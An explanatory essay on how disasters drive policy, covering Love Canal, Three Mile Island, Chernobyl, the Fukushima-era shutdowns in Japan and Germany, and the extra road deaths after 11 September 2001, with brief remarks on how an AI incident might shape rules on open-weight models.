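Everyone involved in a cascade may be behaving sensibly, since following others is often the best option for someone with no information. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". These may be activists, officials or businesses, such as companies that publicise enormous court awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that availability entrepreneurs' campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto a neglected problem.

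Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal there, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local board of education for $1. The city let more than 200 houses be built around it. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the EPA did not consider threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read the newspaper stories, went door to door organising protests and later took a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

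Officials had strong reasons to act regardless of the evidence. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two, which led other residents to ask why their own health mattered less. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were shouting "murderer" at him. He agreed to relocate 239 families. Within days scientists re-examined the evidence and began to say that the danger had been exaggerated. Carey toned down his statements, but the fear kept growing. In 1980 someone leaked a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it and rejected it as flawed. That May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

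The EPA was already drafting a law on abandoned waste sites before Love Canal made headlines in 1978, but the publicity won the votes needed to pass one. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion for five years of clean-ups. Follow-up studies that Kuran and Sunstein cite found no unusual pattern of illness among the residents. Those findings may be slightly too reassuring, since researchers at the state health department reported in 2011 that women living there before the evacuation had had more premature births than expected. Even so, the medical evidence had little influence on what the state and federal governments did.

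Proposals to license AI developers or restrict open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) have also circulated for years. A serious AI incident would probably revive one of them, and it might not be the one that would have prevented the incident.

### Why many disasters change little

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The idea comes from John Kingdon, who thought of problems, proposals and politics as separate streams that occasionally meet, briefly opening a "window of opportunity" to change policy. Focusing events work differently from one policy area to another, as the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains, and some have hardly any effect on policy.

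Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events for decades, found that whether a disaster changes policy often depends on whether an organised group already has proposals when it happens. In the United States, earthquakes have a community of scientists and engineers with proposals for building codes and research. Hurricanes long had no comparable community, so Congress responded to them mostly with relief money. Similarly, an accident at a small army reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961, and part of the core of a commercial reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, but neither changed national policy much because there was no large anti-nuclear movement to take it up.

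A focusing event can also lead to a reform that weakens protection against something else. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the move made little sense, since the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well. The failures were in intelligence and immigration control, yet the FBI and CIA stayed outside the new department. FEMA was politically weaker and could not. It lost its preparedness work to another part of the department, and federal money went to equipment for responding to terrorist attacks while attention to floods and storms declined.

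Hurricane Katrina then overwhelmed the response system in 2005. The reorganisation doesn't fully explain the failure. The Bush administration had abolished FEMA's main programme for reducing disaster damage before the attacks, New Orleans failed to carry out its own emergency plan, and a storm of that size might have overwhelmed the old agency too. But the case shows that a change in an agency's priorities can create a countervailing risk even if the public's behaviour doesn't change.

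### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the surrounding area.

The accident came twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. In the film, a character warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history by the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the film as the latest contribution to a national argument about nuclear power that had grown more bitter throughout the 1970s. Reporters, activists and the industry had all taken sides before the accident.

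Officials then made the alarm worse by contradicting themselves, which gave residents reason to doubt later statements. On Wednesday morning the lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control, and that afternoon he complained that the company had misled the state. On Thursday reporters heard that the danger was over for people off the site. On Friday, after a further release of radiation, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people went. On Saturday news spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and on Sunday NRC experts concluded that it could not. Walker thinks residents had good cause for alarm.

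The best record of the effect on opinion is *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls in the magazine *Resources*. In October 1978 supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by two to one in the Harris poll. The lead for building more plants then moved as follows:

| Date of Harris poll | Lead of supporters over opponents |
|---|---|
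| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The autumn dip came when a presidential commission led by John Kemeny published its report on the accident, putting the story back in the news. Nine months after the accident, the lead had recovered to about half its earlier size.

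Answers to other poll questions barely changed. A week after the Three Mile Island accident, 67% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% the previous October. Even before the accident, Americans opposed having a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%. But in three early polls, between half and three-quarters of people rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event, so for many people it had high signal value as a warning of future accidents.

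Poll results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Between 67% and 75% of people supported a pause on new plants until safety questions were answered, yet only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Only 15% to 20% wanted every plant closed permanently, but a politician could have found a poll to support nearly any less drastic policy.

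The government and the industry responded fairly close to the middle of this range. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, then required better operator training, clearer control rooms, and emergency plans for the area around each plant. President Carter gave the commission's chairman more power but did not adopt Kemeny's proposal to replace the five commissioners with a single head. The companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compared plants and put pressure on the worst. These changes sensibly addressed the causes of the accident and left existing reactors running, so few users had to switch to coal. They caused much more difficulty for the owners of plants under construction, who had to alter half-finished buildings.

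The same accident had different effects in other countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose sharply in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, according to *The Accident Heard Around the World*, another article in *Resources*. In France, opposition fell slightly, if it changed at all, even though 76% of the French regarded the accident as serious.

*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) uses a poll series that began in 1974 to show that US opinion became ambivalent, then turned firmly negative after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Bisconti Research) dates the lasting fall in support for new plants to about 1982, and suggests that people stopped seeing a need for them once the energy crisis had passed. Bisconti specialises in polling on nuclear energy and tends to argue the industry's case, but the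 timing suggests that the earlier accident was only part of the reason for the fall.

### Who gained from Chernobyl

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a paper marked as preliminary, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) asked whether coal, oil and gas interests used the Chernobyl disaster against nuclear power. After 1986, yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.3 to 0.7 per country across the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, and by 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 that were democracies in 1985. Interest groups have more ways to influence policy in a democracy, so the economists looked for their influence in the United States and Britain.

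They first compared 381 American fossil-fuel firms with other political donors from 1979 to 2014. The fossil-fuel firms' donations rose by about 40% relative to the others in the election cycle of the accident and by 49% over the following decade, though both estimates are only marginally significant. The firms' donations rose again, by about 145%, after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

Makarin and colleagues then matched donations to more than 37,000 individual votes on nuclear bills in Congress. After Chernobyl, but not before, politicians tended to vote against nuclear power more often when they received more fossil-fuel money. The shift was largest on close votes and on the 37 bills that most directly affected nuclear investment. This is suggestive evidence that donations changed votes, but companies may also have given more to politicians who had already lost faith in nuclear power.

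Fossil-fuel companies did not buy noticeably more newspaper advertising after the accident. But newspapers that had relied more on fossil-fuel advertising beforehand turned more sharply against nuclear power. The economists used ChatGPT to classify articles from the three largest dailies in each state. Doubling the fossil-fuel share of a paper's earlier advertising was associated with over 20% more anti-nuclear articles. Editors may have been protecting their revenue, or papers in coal and oil regions may have had readers who disliked competition from nuclear power.

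The British evidence is cleaner. Trade unions openly sponsored particular Labour members of Parliament (MPs), and the miners had just lost a year-long strike against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. In data from 1983 to 1989, MPs sponsored by mining unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl by 0.128 a month more than other MPs did, or about one extra speech every eight months. The average for all MPs was 0.021 a month. The increase began around the 1987 general election, not in the weeks after the accident. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health or clean water, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

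Lobbying of this kind is legal and normal. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post on the paper, dismisses it as "just how democracy works". But it can increase total harm, because the group that gains most from a restriction is often the one that sells the more dangerous substitute. Coal producers had good reason to draw attention to meltdowns but not to soot. A company that sells access to its own AI model would have a similar interest in restrictions on free, downloadable models, even if those were safer than its own.

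### What Chernobyl may have cost

Makarin and colleagues found a countervailing risk within the nuclear industry. Democracies built few new plants after 1986 but still needed the electricity, so they kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates. The average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to reactors in other countries. Using records of past incidents, most of them far smaller than a meltdown, they estimated that older reactors and older designs have more accidents. The predicted risk per reactor in democracies therefore rose by about a quarter of the average for all countries, though a country with fewer reactors could still have fewer accidents in total.

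The other harm was air pollution. The economists used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much the air in the nearest city improved when a nuclear plant started up. They converted that improvement into life expectancy and estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 life years. To estimate how many plants the world had lost, they multiplied their smallest estimate of the fall in growth, 0.301 reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389. Multiplying 389 by 816,000 gives the paper's headline figure of about 318 million lost life years. Separate projections for the United States and Britain give 141 million and 33 million.

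The economists say that the figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, and they could not quantify the meltdowns that a smaller industry may have avoided. The total is also probably too high, because the 816,000 is the effect of a whole plant, which may have several reactors, while the 389 is a number of reactors.

The calculation also assumes that without Chernobyl the industry would have kept growing at its earlier pace for 38 years, and there are good reasons to doubt that. American utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then less than half as fast. High interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. The earlier boom also depended partly on manufacturers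 selling plants at a loss. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money, and Westinghouse responded with similar offers. Walker estimates that the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The timing is also hard to explain. A reactor took roughly a decade to build, so the number starting up in 1987 mostly reflected decisions from the 1970s. In the United States, the number of operating reactors kept rising after Chernobyl as utilities finished old projects, and peaked at 112 in 1990. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the study, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could take effect faster than a fall in orders. That version also reported a bigger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves,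 which falling demand alone would not explain.

Cost and fear overlap as explanations, because regulators raised some of the costs by changing rules while plants were under construction. But the slowdown had clearly begun before 1986, at least in the country with the most reactors. Chernobyl probably stopped some plants. The clearest case is Italy, where a 1987 referendum led to a ban on new plants and the closure of existing ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The true number of plants it stopped is probably far below 389. If it were a tenth of that, and each plant saved a tenth as many life years as the study estimates, the loss would still be about 3 million life years. The study's finding that life years were lost is therefore easier to believe than its estimate of how many, although the life years saved by any avoided meltdowns would have to be subtracted.

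### Why the rules stay

Alarm over an accident usually fades long before the resulting rule is repealed. An official who relaxes a safety rule will take the blame if another accident follows, but nobody will trace a death from coal smoke to an official who kept a reactor rule in place. Repealing a rule also takes about as much work as making one, and this time no accident has created the political opportunity. The rule stays in force by default unless the law contains a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date.

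Some firms also come to depend on the rule. Those that have paid to comply don't want newcomers to avoid the cost, and others make their living from compliance. Public beliefs can last as well. In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples from Love Canal and the surrounding area and found no evidence of contamination. Five years later Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above water pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to clean-ups.

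Sometimes a rule changes only after a second disaster exposes what the first reform neglected. In 2006, after Katrina, Congress returned preparedness work to FEMA. Regulators have taken much longer to reconsider nuclear rules. In May 2026 Bisconti Research found that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, and by then the NRC was considering whether to exempt some plants from off-site emergency planning, according to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. The commission had strengthened those requirements after Three Mile Island, 47 years earlier. Some of them may still be worth keeping, and a favourable poll is no better a guide to that than public alarm was in 1979.

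## Nuclear shutdowns after accidents and the deaths that followed

The estimate of the harm that followed Chernobyl depended on guessing how many plants the world would otherwise have built. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan left better evidence, because Japan and Germany both shut down existing reactors on known dates. Economists could see which power stations replaced them and what happened to prices. Most of them conclude that the shutdowns led to extra deaths. For Japan, though, the two main estimates differ by a factor of about seven, and a third team found a change in the opposite direction. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely another accident was, which is what a government most needs to know when deciding whether to close its reactors.

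### Japan's shutdown and the price of electricity

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The wave cut the power to the cooling system, and several reactor cores melted. The government ordered urgent shutdowns in the areas with the highest earthquake risk, then gradually suspended the other reactors as public worry grew. Before the accident, nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. By May 2012 none of the country's 54 reactors was running, and apart from a temporary restart at the Oi plant, none ran again until August 2015.

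Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants and imported fuel for them. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years, at an average cost of 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income. The government regulated household prices, so each regional company had to apply for permission to raise them, and prices rose in jumps at different times. Between January 2011 and December 2014 the price rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, 33% in Hokkaido and 29% in Kansai, the region around Osaka.

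Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used this unevenness to estimate how many people died because they heated their homes less. They collected monthly figures from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population.

They first found that a 10% price increase cut household electricity use by about 3% after about two months, roughly how long it takes for a higher bill to arrive and change someone's habits. The response was clearer in winter than in summer, which matters because most Japanese homes outside the far north use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling.

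Next they measured how many people cold weather kills by comparing the same city in the same month of different years. A day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.67% relative to a mild day. Finally, they tested the effect of electricity prices and found that cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. A 10% higher price raised the usual effect of freezing hours on deaths by about a third. The extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, as expected, since cold thickens the blood and narrows the vessels. Higher prices had no clear effect on deaths in hot weather.

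Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,683 deaths a year in the 21 cities to freezing temperatures, and 320 of those to the price increases, or 1,280 over the four years from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of the country had the same weather and responded the same way, the national total would be over 4,500. By comparison, scientists have projected that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people.

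This estimate may be too high, because the shutdown probably did not cause all of the price rise. Prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear plants, partly because oil was expensive in those years. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, calculate that only about 45% of the price rise came from changes in the companies' basic tariffs. The rest came from imported fuel costs and a surcharge for renewable energy, and at least the surcharge would have existed without the shutdown. If the shutdown caused only 45% of the price rise, the national figure falls to about 2,000 deaths. The estimate may also be too low, because Neidell and colleagues based the 320 deaths a year on an average price rise of 5.8% a year, and by 2014 prices in most of the regions they studied were much more than 5.8% above their level before the accident. They also found that prices stayed at least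 10% above that level in every later year they checked, so some of the harm probably continued after 2014.

### The campaign to save electricity

Raising electricity prices took about two years of negotiation, and the country needed to avoid blackouts immediately, so the government also asked people to use less and set regional savings targets for the summer. The Tokyo region's target in 2011 was 15%. Kansai, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, had an average target of 10%. The region around Nagoya, which had relied on it much less, had an average target of 3.4%, and Okinawa had none.

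The campaign focused mainly on air conditioning because it accounts for about half of household electricity use in a Japanese summer. It used posters and television spots to tell people to set the thermostat to 28°C or, better still, to use a fan. Many households complied voluntarily. One survey found that the average setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

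He and Tanaka tested whether extreme temperatures became deadlier where the targets were higher. They used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the tsunami devastated. Each day with an average temperature above 30°C added 0.093 deaths per 100,000 people without a target and 0.245 with the average target of 8.2%. Ambulance journeys for heatstroke on such days rose by about half. Younger adults also suffered more heatstroke, but nearly all the extra deaths were among people over 65.

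In total, He and Tanaka estimate that saving electricity led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. About 60% of them were in summer. They checked the result by shuffling the electricity-saving targets among prefectures and months 1,000 times. The real targets had a stronger association with heat deaths than about 99% of the shuffled ones.

Their figures imply that roughly nine-tenths of the summer deaths happened on days averaging between 25°C and 30°C. Each of these days added far fewer deaths than a very hot day, but there were about 55 of them a year, compared with about three averaging above 30°C. A small error in the estimate for an ordinary warm day would therefore change the total by thousands.

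### A study that found the opposite

In *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues found that heat became less deadly in the prefectures where electricity use fell most, although they had expected the opposite. They compared daily deaths from May to September in all 47 prefectures between 2008–2010 and 2011–2012. In the 15 prefectures where electricity use fell by more than 10%, the risk of dying on the hottest days was 17% higher than on a typical warm-season day before the earthquake, and 6% higher afterwards. Kim and colleagues express this as a 9% fall in heat-related mortality, and report a 5% fall for days that were hot but less extreme. Heat-related mortality changed little in the other 32 prefectures.

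They then checked whether heat killed more people in Tokyo on days when electricity use was further below its expected level, and found no sign that it did.

| | Neidell and colleagues | He and Tanaka | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2007–2014 | 2008–2015 | 2008–2012 |
| Places | 21 large cities | 44 prefectures | 47 prefectures |
| Season | All year | All year | May to September |
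| Measure of the shutdown's effect | Price of electricity | Government savings target | Actual fall in electricity use |
| Result | At least 1,280 extra deaths in four years, all from cold | About 7,710 extra deaths a year, most of them in summer | Heat-related mortality 5–9% lower where use fell most |

The disagreement is partly about timing. He and Tanaka found the strongest effect from 2013 to 2015, after Kim and colleagues' data end. But this timing also raises a doubt about He and Tanaka's result. Tokyo's electricity-saving target was highest in 2011, and one would expect people to save the most in that first summer, when the danger of blackouts was greatest.

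The comparison groups differ as well. Kim and colleagues treat 32 prefectures as less affected, but nearly every region had a savings target by 2012, so for half of the later period they are comparing places with larger and smaller cuts. The 15 prefectures that saved most also started with a much higher risk from heat than the others and ended at about the same level. Some of that fall may have been a return to normal after a few unusually bad summers.

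Kim and colleagues count deaths up to ten days after a hot day, while He and Tanaka count deaths over the next two months. If heat weakens elderly people who then die weeks later, only the longer period would include those deaths, but other factors can influence the result more easily over a longer period.

Kim and colleagues' electricity data also combine homes with offices and factories. An office that turns down its air conditioning does little harm to an 85-year-old at home, so total use could fall a lot with little change in danger. The government and others also gave advice on avoiding heatstroke alongside the advice on saving power, telling people to drink more water, wear hats and hang blinds. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may have outweighed the loss of cooling. If so, the campaign's harm depended on how well it was run, and a government that has to ration electricity could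 prevent much of that harm cheaply.

The evidence about winter is more consistent. About 40% of the deaths He and Tanaka estimate, or roughly 3,000 a year, were outside the summer. They calculate that prices explain 40–70% of the fall in winter electricity use. If deaths rose in proportion to the fall in use, prices would account for 1,100 to 2,200 of these deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues estimate about 1,100 a year nationally. The agreement is encouraging, but the two teams used similar methods and overlapping death records. He and Tanaka also had to assume that a target set for the summer measured how much electricity people saved in winter.

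The shutdown probably caused at least several hundred deaths a year from cold, and quite possibly a few thousand. The summer deaths could be anywhere from zero to about 5,000 a year. Adding the two totals would count some deaths twice, because He and Tanaka's already includes some of the effect of higher prices.

All of these numbers also share a problem, which is that the shutdown was not the only cause of the electricity shortage. The earthquake and tsunami damaged several conventional power stations as well as nuclear ones, so people around Tokyo would have had to save electricity in the summer of 2011 whatever the government had decided about other reactors. He and Tanaka also point out that the savings prevented blackouts, which could have done more damage. The later deaths are easier to blame on the shutdown, because by then the government could have restarted reactors instead.

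Both totals also leave out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel. He and Tanaka did not find dirtier air in the prefectures with higher targets, perhaps because Japan's power stations are far from its cities and have strict pollution limits. But their estimate for fine particles is too imprecise to rule out a rise of several per cent.

### Deaths from the evacuation

Evacuating the area around Fukushima Daiichi appears to have killed about ten times as many people as the radiation will. Neidell and colleagues cite a count by the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015, and a year later the newspaper's count had reached 1,368. The deaths in the fifth year suggest that long displacement did much of the harm, in addition to the initial rush to leave.

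This does not show that the evacuation was a mistake. The projection of 130 radiation deaths takes the evacuation into account, and the number would have been higher if people had stayed. Officials also had to decide within hours, without knowing how much more radiation would escape. Judging the evacuation would require an estimate of radiation deaths without it, and ideally another for a smaller or shorter evacuation.

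Evacuation deaths are part of the harm that closing other reactors prevents, because any future accident would probably lead to another evacuation. Adding them to the 130 gives a toll for Fukushima of about 1,500. Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did, but this is true only of their national figure of 4,500. The deaths they estimated directly, in 21 cities, were slightly fewer than the accident's.

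### Was the risk in Japan large enough?

The ban formula compares the deaths from cold with the chance of another accident multiplied by its toll. Comparing 4,500 deaths with 1,500 is also not quite right, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened.

Before Fukushima, the world's nuclear plants had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated at the top of the international severity scale, which is about one per 7,500 reactor-years. Japan had about 50 reactors left after the accident, so four years of operation would have been at most 200 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of another such accident would have been roughly 2.7%. For the shutdown to have prevented as many deaths as the 4,500 it may have caused, such an accident would have had to kill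 about 170,000 people.

The worldwide accident record may understate the risk in Japan. Fukushima showed that the plant's owner and its regulators had badly underestimated the danger from tsunamis, and other Japanese reactors also stood on coasts that get large earthquakes. This should raise estimates of their risk a lot. If the remaining reactors were ten times as dangerous as the world average, the break-even toll would fall to about 17,000. That is still more than ten times the toll of Fukushima, but a worse accident near a larger city could conceivably kill that many people.

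There was a good case for stopping the reactors to check them and for keeping the most exposed ones closed. The case for leaving nearly all of them off for more than three years was much weaker, because inspectors could have learned a lot about the tsunami risk in the first year, and each further winter added deaths without adding as much information. The case is weaker still if He and Tanaka's much larger estimate of the deaths is right.

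### Germany's decision

Japan's harm came largely from people using less electricity. In Germany, the main danger was what power stations burned instead.

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. A government of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures so that the newest reactors could run into the 2030s. In the days and weeks after the Fukushima accident, about 250,000 people protested across Germany. Merkel suspended the extension almost at once and took eight older reactors offline, and they never reopened. By May 2011 the government had returned to a version of the original plan. The other reactors closed in stages until the last three shut in 2023.

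Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the phase-out between 2011 and 2017. Comparing the years before and after would have been misleading, because coal also became cheaper, Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity, and companies opened and closed dozens of fossil-fuel plants. The economists needed to know what each power station would have generated in each hour if the reactors had stayed open.

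They had hourly output for individual plants only from 2015 onwards, but they knew the conditions those plants faced from 2010. So they trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly observations to predict how hard each plant would run, given electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and which other plants were available. They estimated imports in the same way, treating each point where power lines cross the border as another plant.

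The model then simulated two scenarios. The first used actual conditions. In the second, the economists assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of their capacity on average, and subtracted that electricity from the amount other plants had to supply. The difference between the two scenarios is the estimated effect of the phase-out. When they tested the model on data it had not seen, it explained 61% of the hourly variation in plants' output and 93% of the variation in yearly averages. The yearly figure matters more because health damage builds up over time.

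On average, nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year (38%) lower than it would have been without the shutdowns. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, more than half, while net imports replaced about 10 and gas about 8. Carbon dioxide emissions from power stations were 13% higher.

In 2019 the economists put the total cost at $12 billion a year. More than 70% of it was the value they placed on about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, most of it from hard coal. A second method, based on readings from air-quality monitors near the plants, gave mortality costs about half as large. They preferred the first because the second left out some pollutants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. Pollution travels much further than that, so their preference seems right, but the gap between the two estimates gives an idea of the uncertainty.

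The estimated cost fell when the paper came out in a journal. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from the equivalent of a little over €10 billion. In *Out of phase*, an article for his university, Deschenes (2022) describes analysis that runs to 2019 and accounts for faster investment in renewables. Accounting for that investment would lower the estimate, because Germany raised its target for renewable electricity after the phase-out decision. Without the phase-out, it might have built fewer wind and solar plants and burned more coal than the simple comparison implies. Deschenes does not say how large this effect is, and other changes may have affected the estimate too.

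The published range probably means fewer deaths as well. If air pollution deaths are still about 70% of the cost, and the economists value each one as before, the range corresponds to roughly 300 to 800 deaths a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by WePlanet, estimates 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year over the 15 years since 2011. This is well above the academic estimates, partly because later closures took more nuclear power off the grid, but it also comes from a group that campaigns for nuclear power.

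Fukushima may not have caused all of these deaths. The economists assume that without the 2011 decision the closed reactors would have kept running through the period, as the 2010 extension allowed. But that extension was unpopular and only months old, and a later government might have reversed it even without an accident. Under the original plan, many older reactors would have closed during the 2010s anyway. The figures are good estimates of the deaths caused by closing the reactors, but upper estimates of the deaths caused by the reaction to the accident.

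### How much accident risk did Germany avoid?

Jarvis and colleagues compare their estimate of the phase-out's cost with published estimates of the harm from nuclear accidents and waste, which range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. At $3 per megawatt-hour, the phase-out avoided about $0.2 billion of harm a year. Even at $30, it would have avoided only $1.6 billion. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

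The margin looks smaller when the phase-out's cost is compared with the expected cost of the accidents it might prevent. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. Suppose an accident in Germany would cost the same, and that the phase-out took about nine reactors out of service in a typical year. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, each reactor's yearly accident risk would have to be between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 300. The worldwide record is nearer 1 in 7,500, so the phase-out isn't justified at that risk anywhere in the range. At the favourable end, however, the risk would only have to be about four times the recorded rate, and a reasonable person could think that the record understates it by that much. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could also cost more than Fukushima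 did.

If only deaths count, the phase-out does much worse. The nine closed reactors would have had to have an accident with Fukushima's toll, about 1,500 deaths, every two to five years to match 300 to 800 air pollution deaths a year. Fukushima's cost is mostly money spent on things like cleanup and compensation. That is a real loss, but anyone who defends the phase-out on the grounds that it saved lives has to believe that German reactors were very dangerous, or that a future accident could be far worse than either of the two that have happened.

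Fukushima also gave Germany less new information than it gave Japan, because German reactors did not face tsunamis. The accident did show that a rich country with excellent engineers could lose control of a reactor, and this persuaded some Germans. But it was a weak reason to close eight reactors within days when the alternative was coal.

The phase-out has stayed popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that this is partly because deaths from air pollution are much harder to see than a nuclear accident. The four companies that owned the nuclear plants lost about $1.6 billion a year in operating profits, but they also owned many fossil-fuel plants, and profits on hard coal rose by 64%. Those profits may have softened their opposition to the phase-out.

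### The Tennessee Valley in the 1980s

The reforms that followed the accident at Three Mile Island left most American reactors running, but later inspections led to long shutdowns at some plants. Two of these plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company in the American South. Both closed in 1985 for several years. The economist Edson Severnini used the closures to study what happened to babies born near the coal plants that replaced the lost nuclear power.

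Coal replaced almost all of the lost electricity, and a single plant, Paradise in Kentucky, produced almost a quarter of the increase in coal power. According to climatechange.ie's summary of the findings, the concentration of particles in the air around Paradise rose by 27% in the 18 months after the shutdown. Average birth weight then fell by about 134 grams in the counties with the most coal pollution, according to Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns*. Babies there were also born earlier. Low birth weight is linked to illness in childhood and lower income later in life.

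The direction of this result is convincing, since the closures were sudden and pollution rose where the theory predicts. The size is harder to accept. A 134-gram fall in birth weight is nearly as large as the usual difference between the babies of smokers and non-smokers, which is a lot for a 27% rise in particles. Few counties were close to the busiest coal plants, so another change there in the same years could have affected the average.

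The accident risk avoided is also different here. Germany closed reactors because of an accident on the other side of the world, while the Tennessee closures followed inspections that gave officials direct evidence about the reactors in question. A reactor that has failed an inspection may be many times more dangerous than an average one. If so, closing it could easily be worth some extra coal smoke. The harm to infants would still count, but the power company could have reduced it by spreading the extra coal generation over plants with cleaner equipment or fewer people living downwind. Severnini found that much of the extra pollution came from one plant, so this choice could have mattered a lot.

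## Air travel, vaccines and vaping after a scare

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, killing about 3,000 people, Americans who were afraid to fly could drive instead. That alternative was obvious, whereas economists needed a model to work out which power stations replaced Germany's closed reactors. The government let planes fly again within days, so the effects on travel came mostly from fear rather than a ban. Although the United States records every fatal road crash, estimates of the extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001 range from 353 to more than 1,000.

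### Extra road deaths after 11 September 2001

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the first estimate in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). He compared road deaths from October to December 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. He found 353 extra deaths, more than the 256 people aboard the four hijacked planes.

*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a full year. Air travel had fallen by 20%, 17% and 12% in the last three months of 2001. Driving on rural interstates, where much long-distance driving takes place, had grown by 1% in the months before the attacks and grew by 5.2% after them. Fatal crashes exceeded the five-year average in every month until September 2002, when both driving and crashes returned to normal. Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes, or 1,595 extra deaths at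 1.06 deaths per crash.

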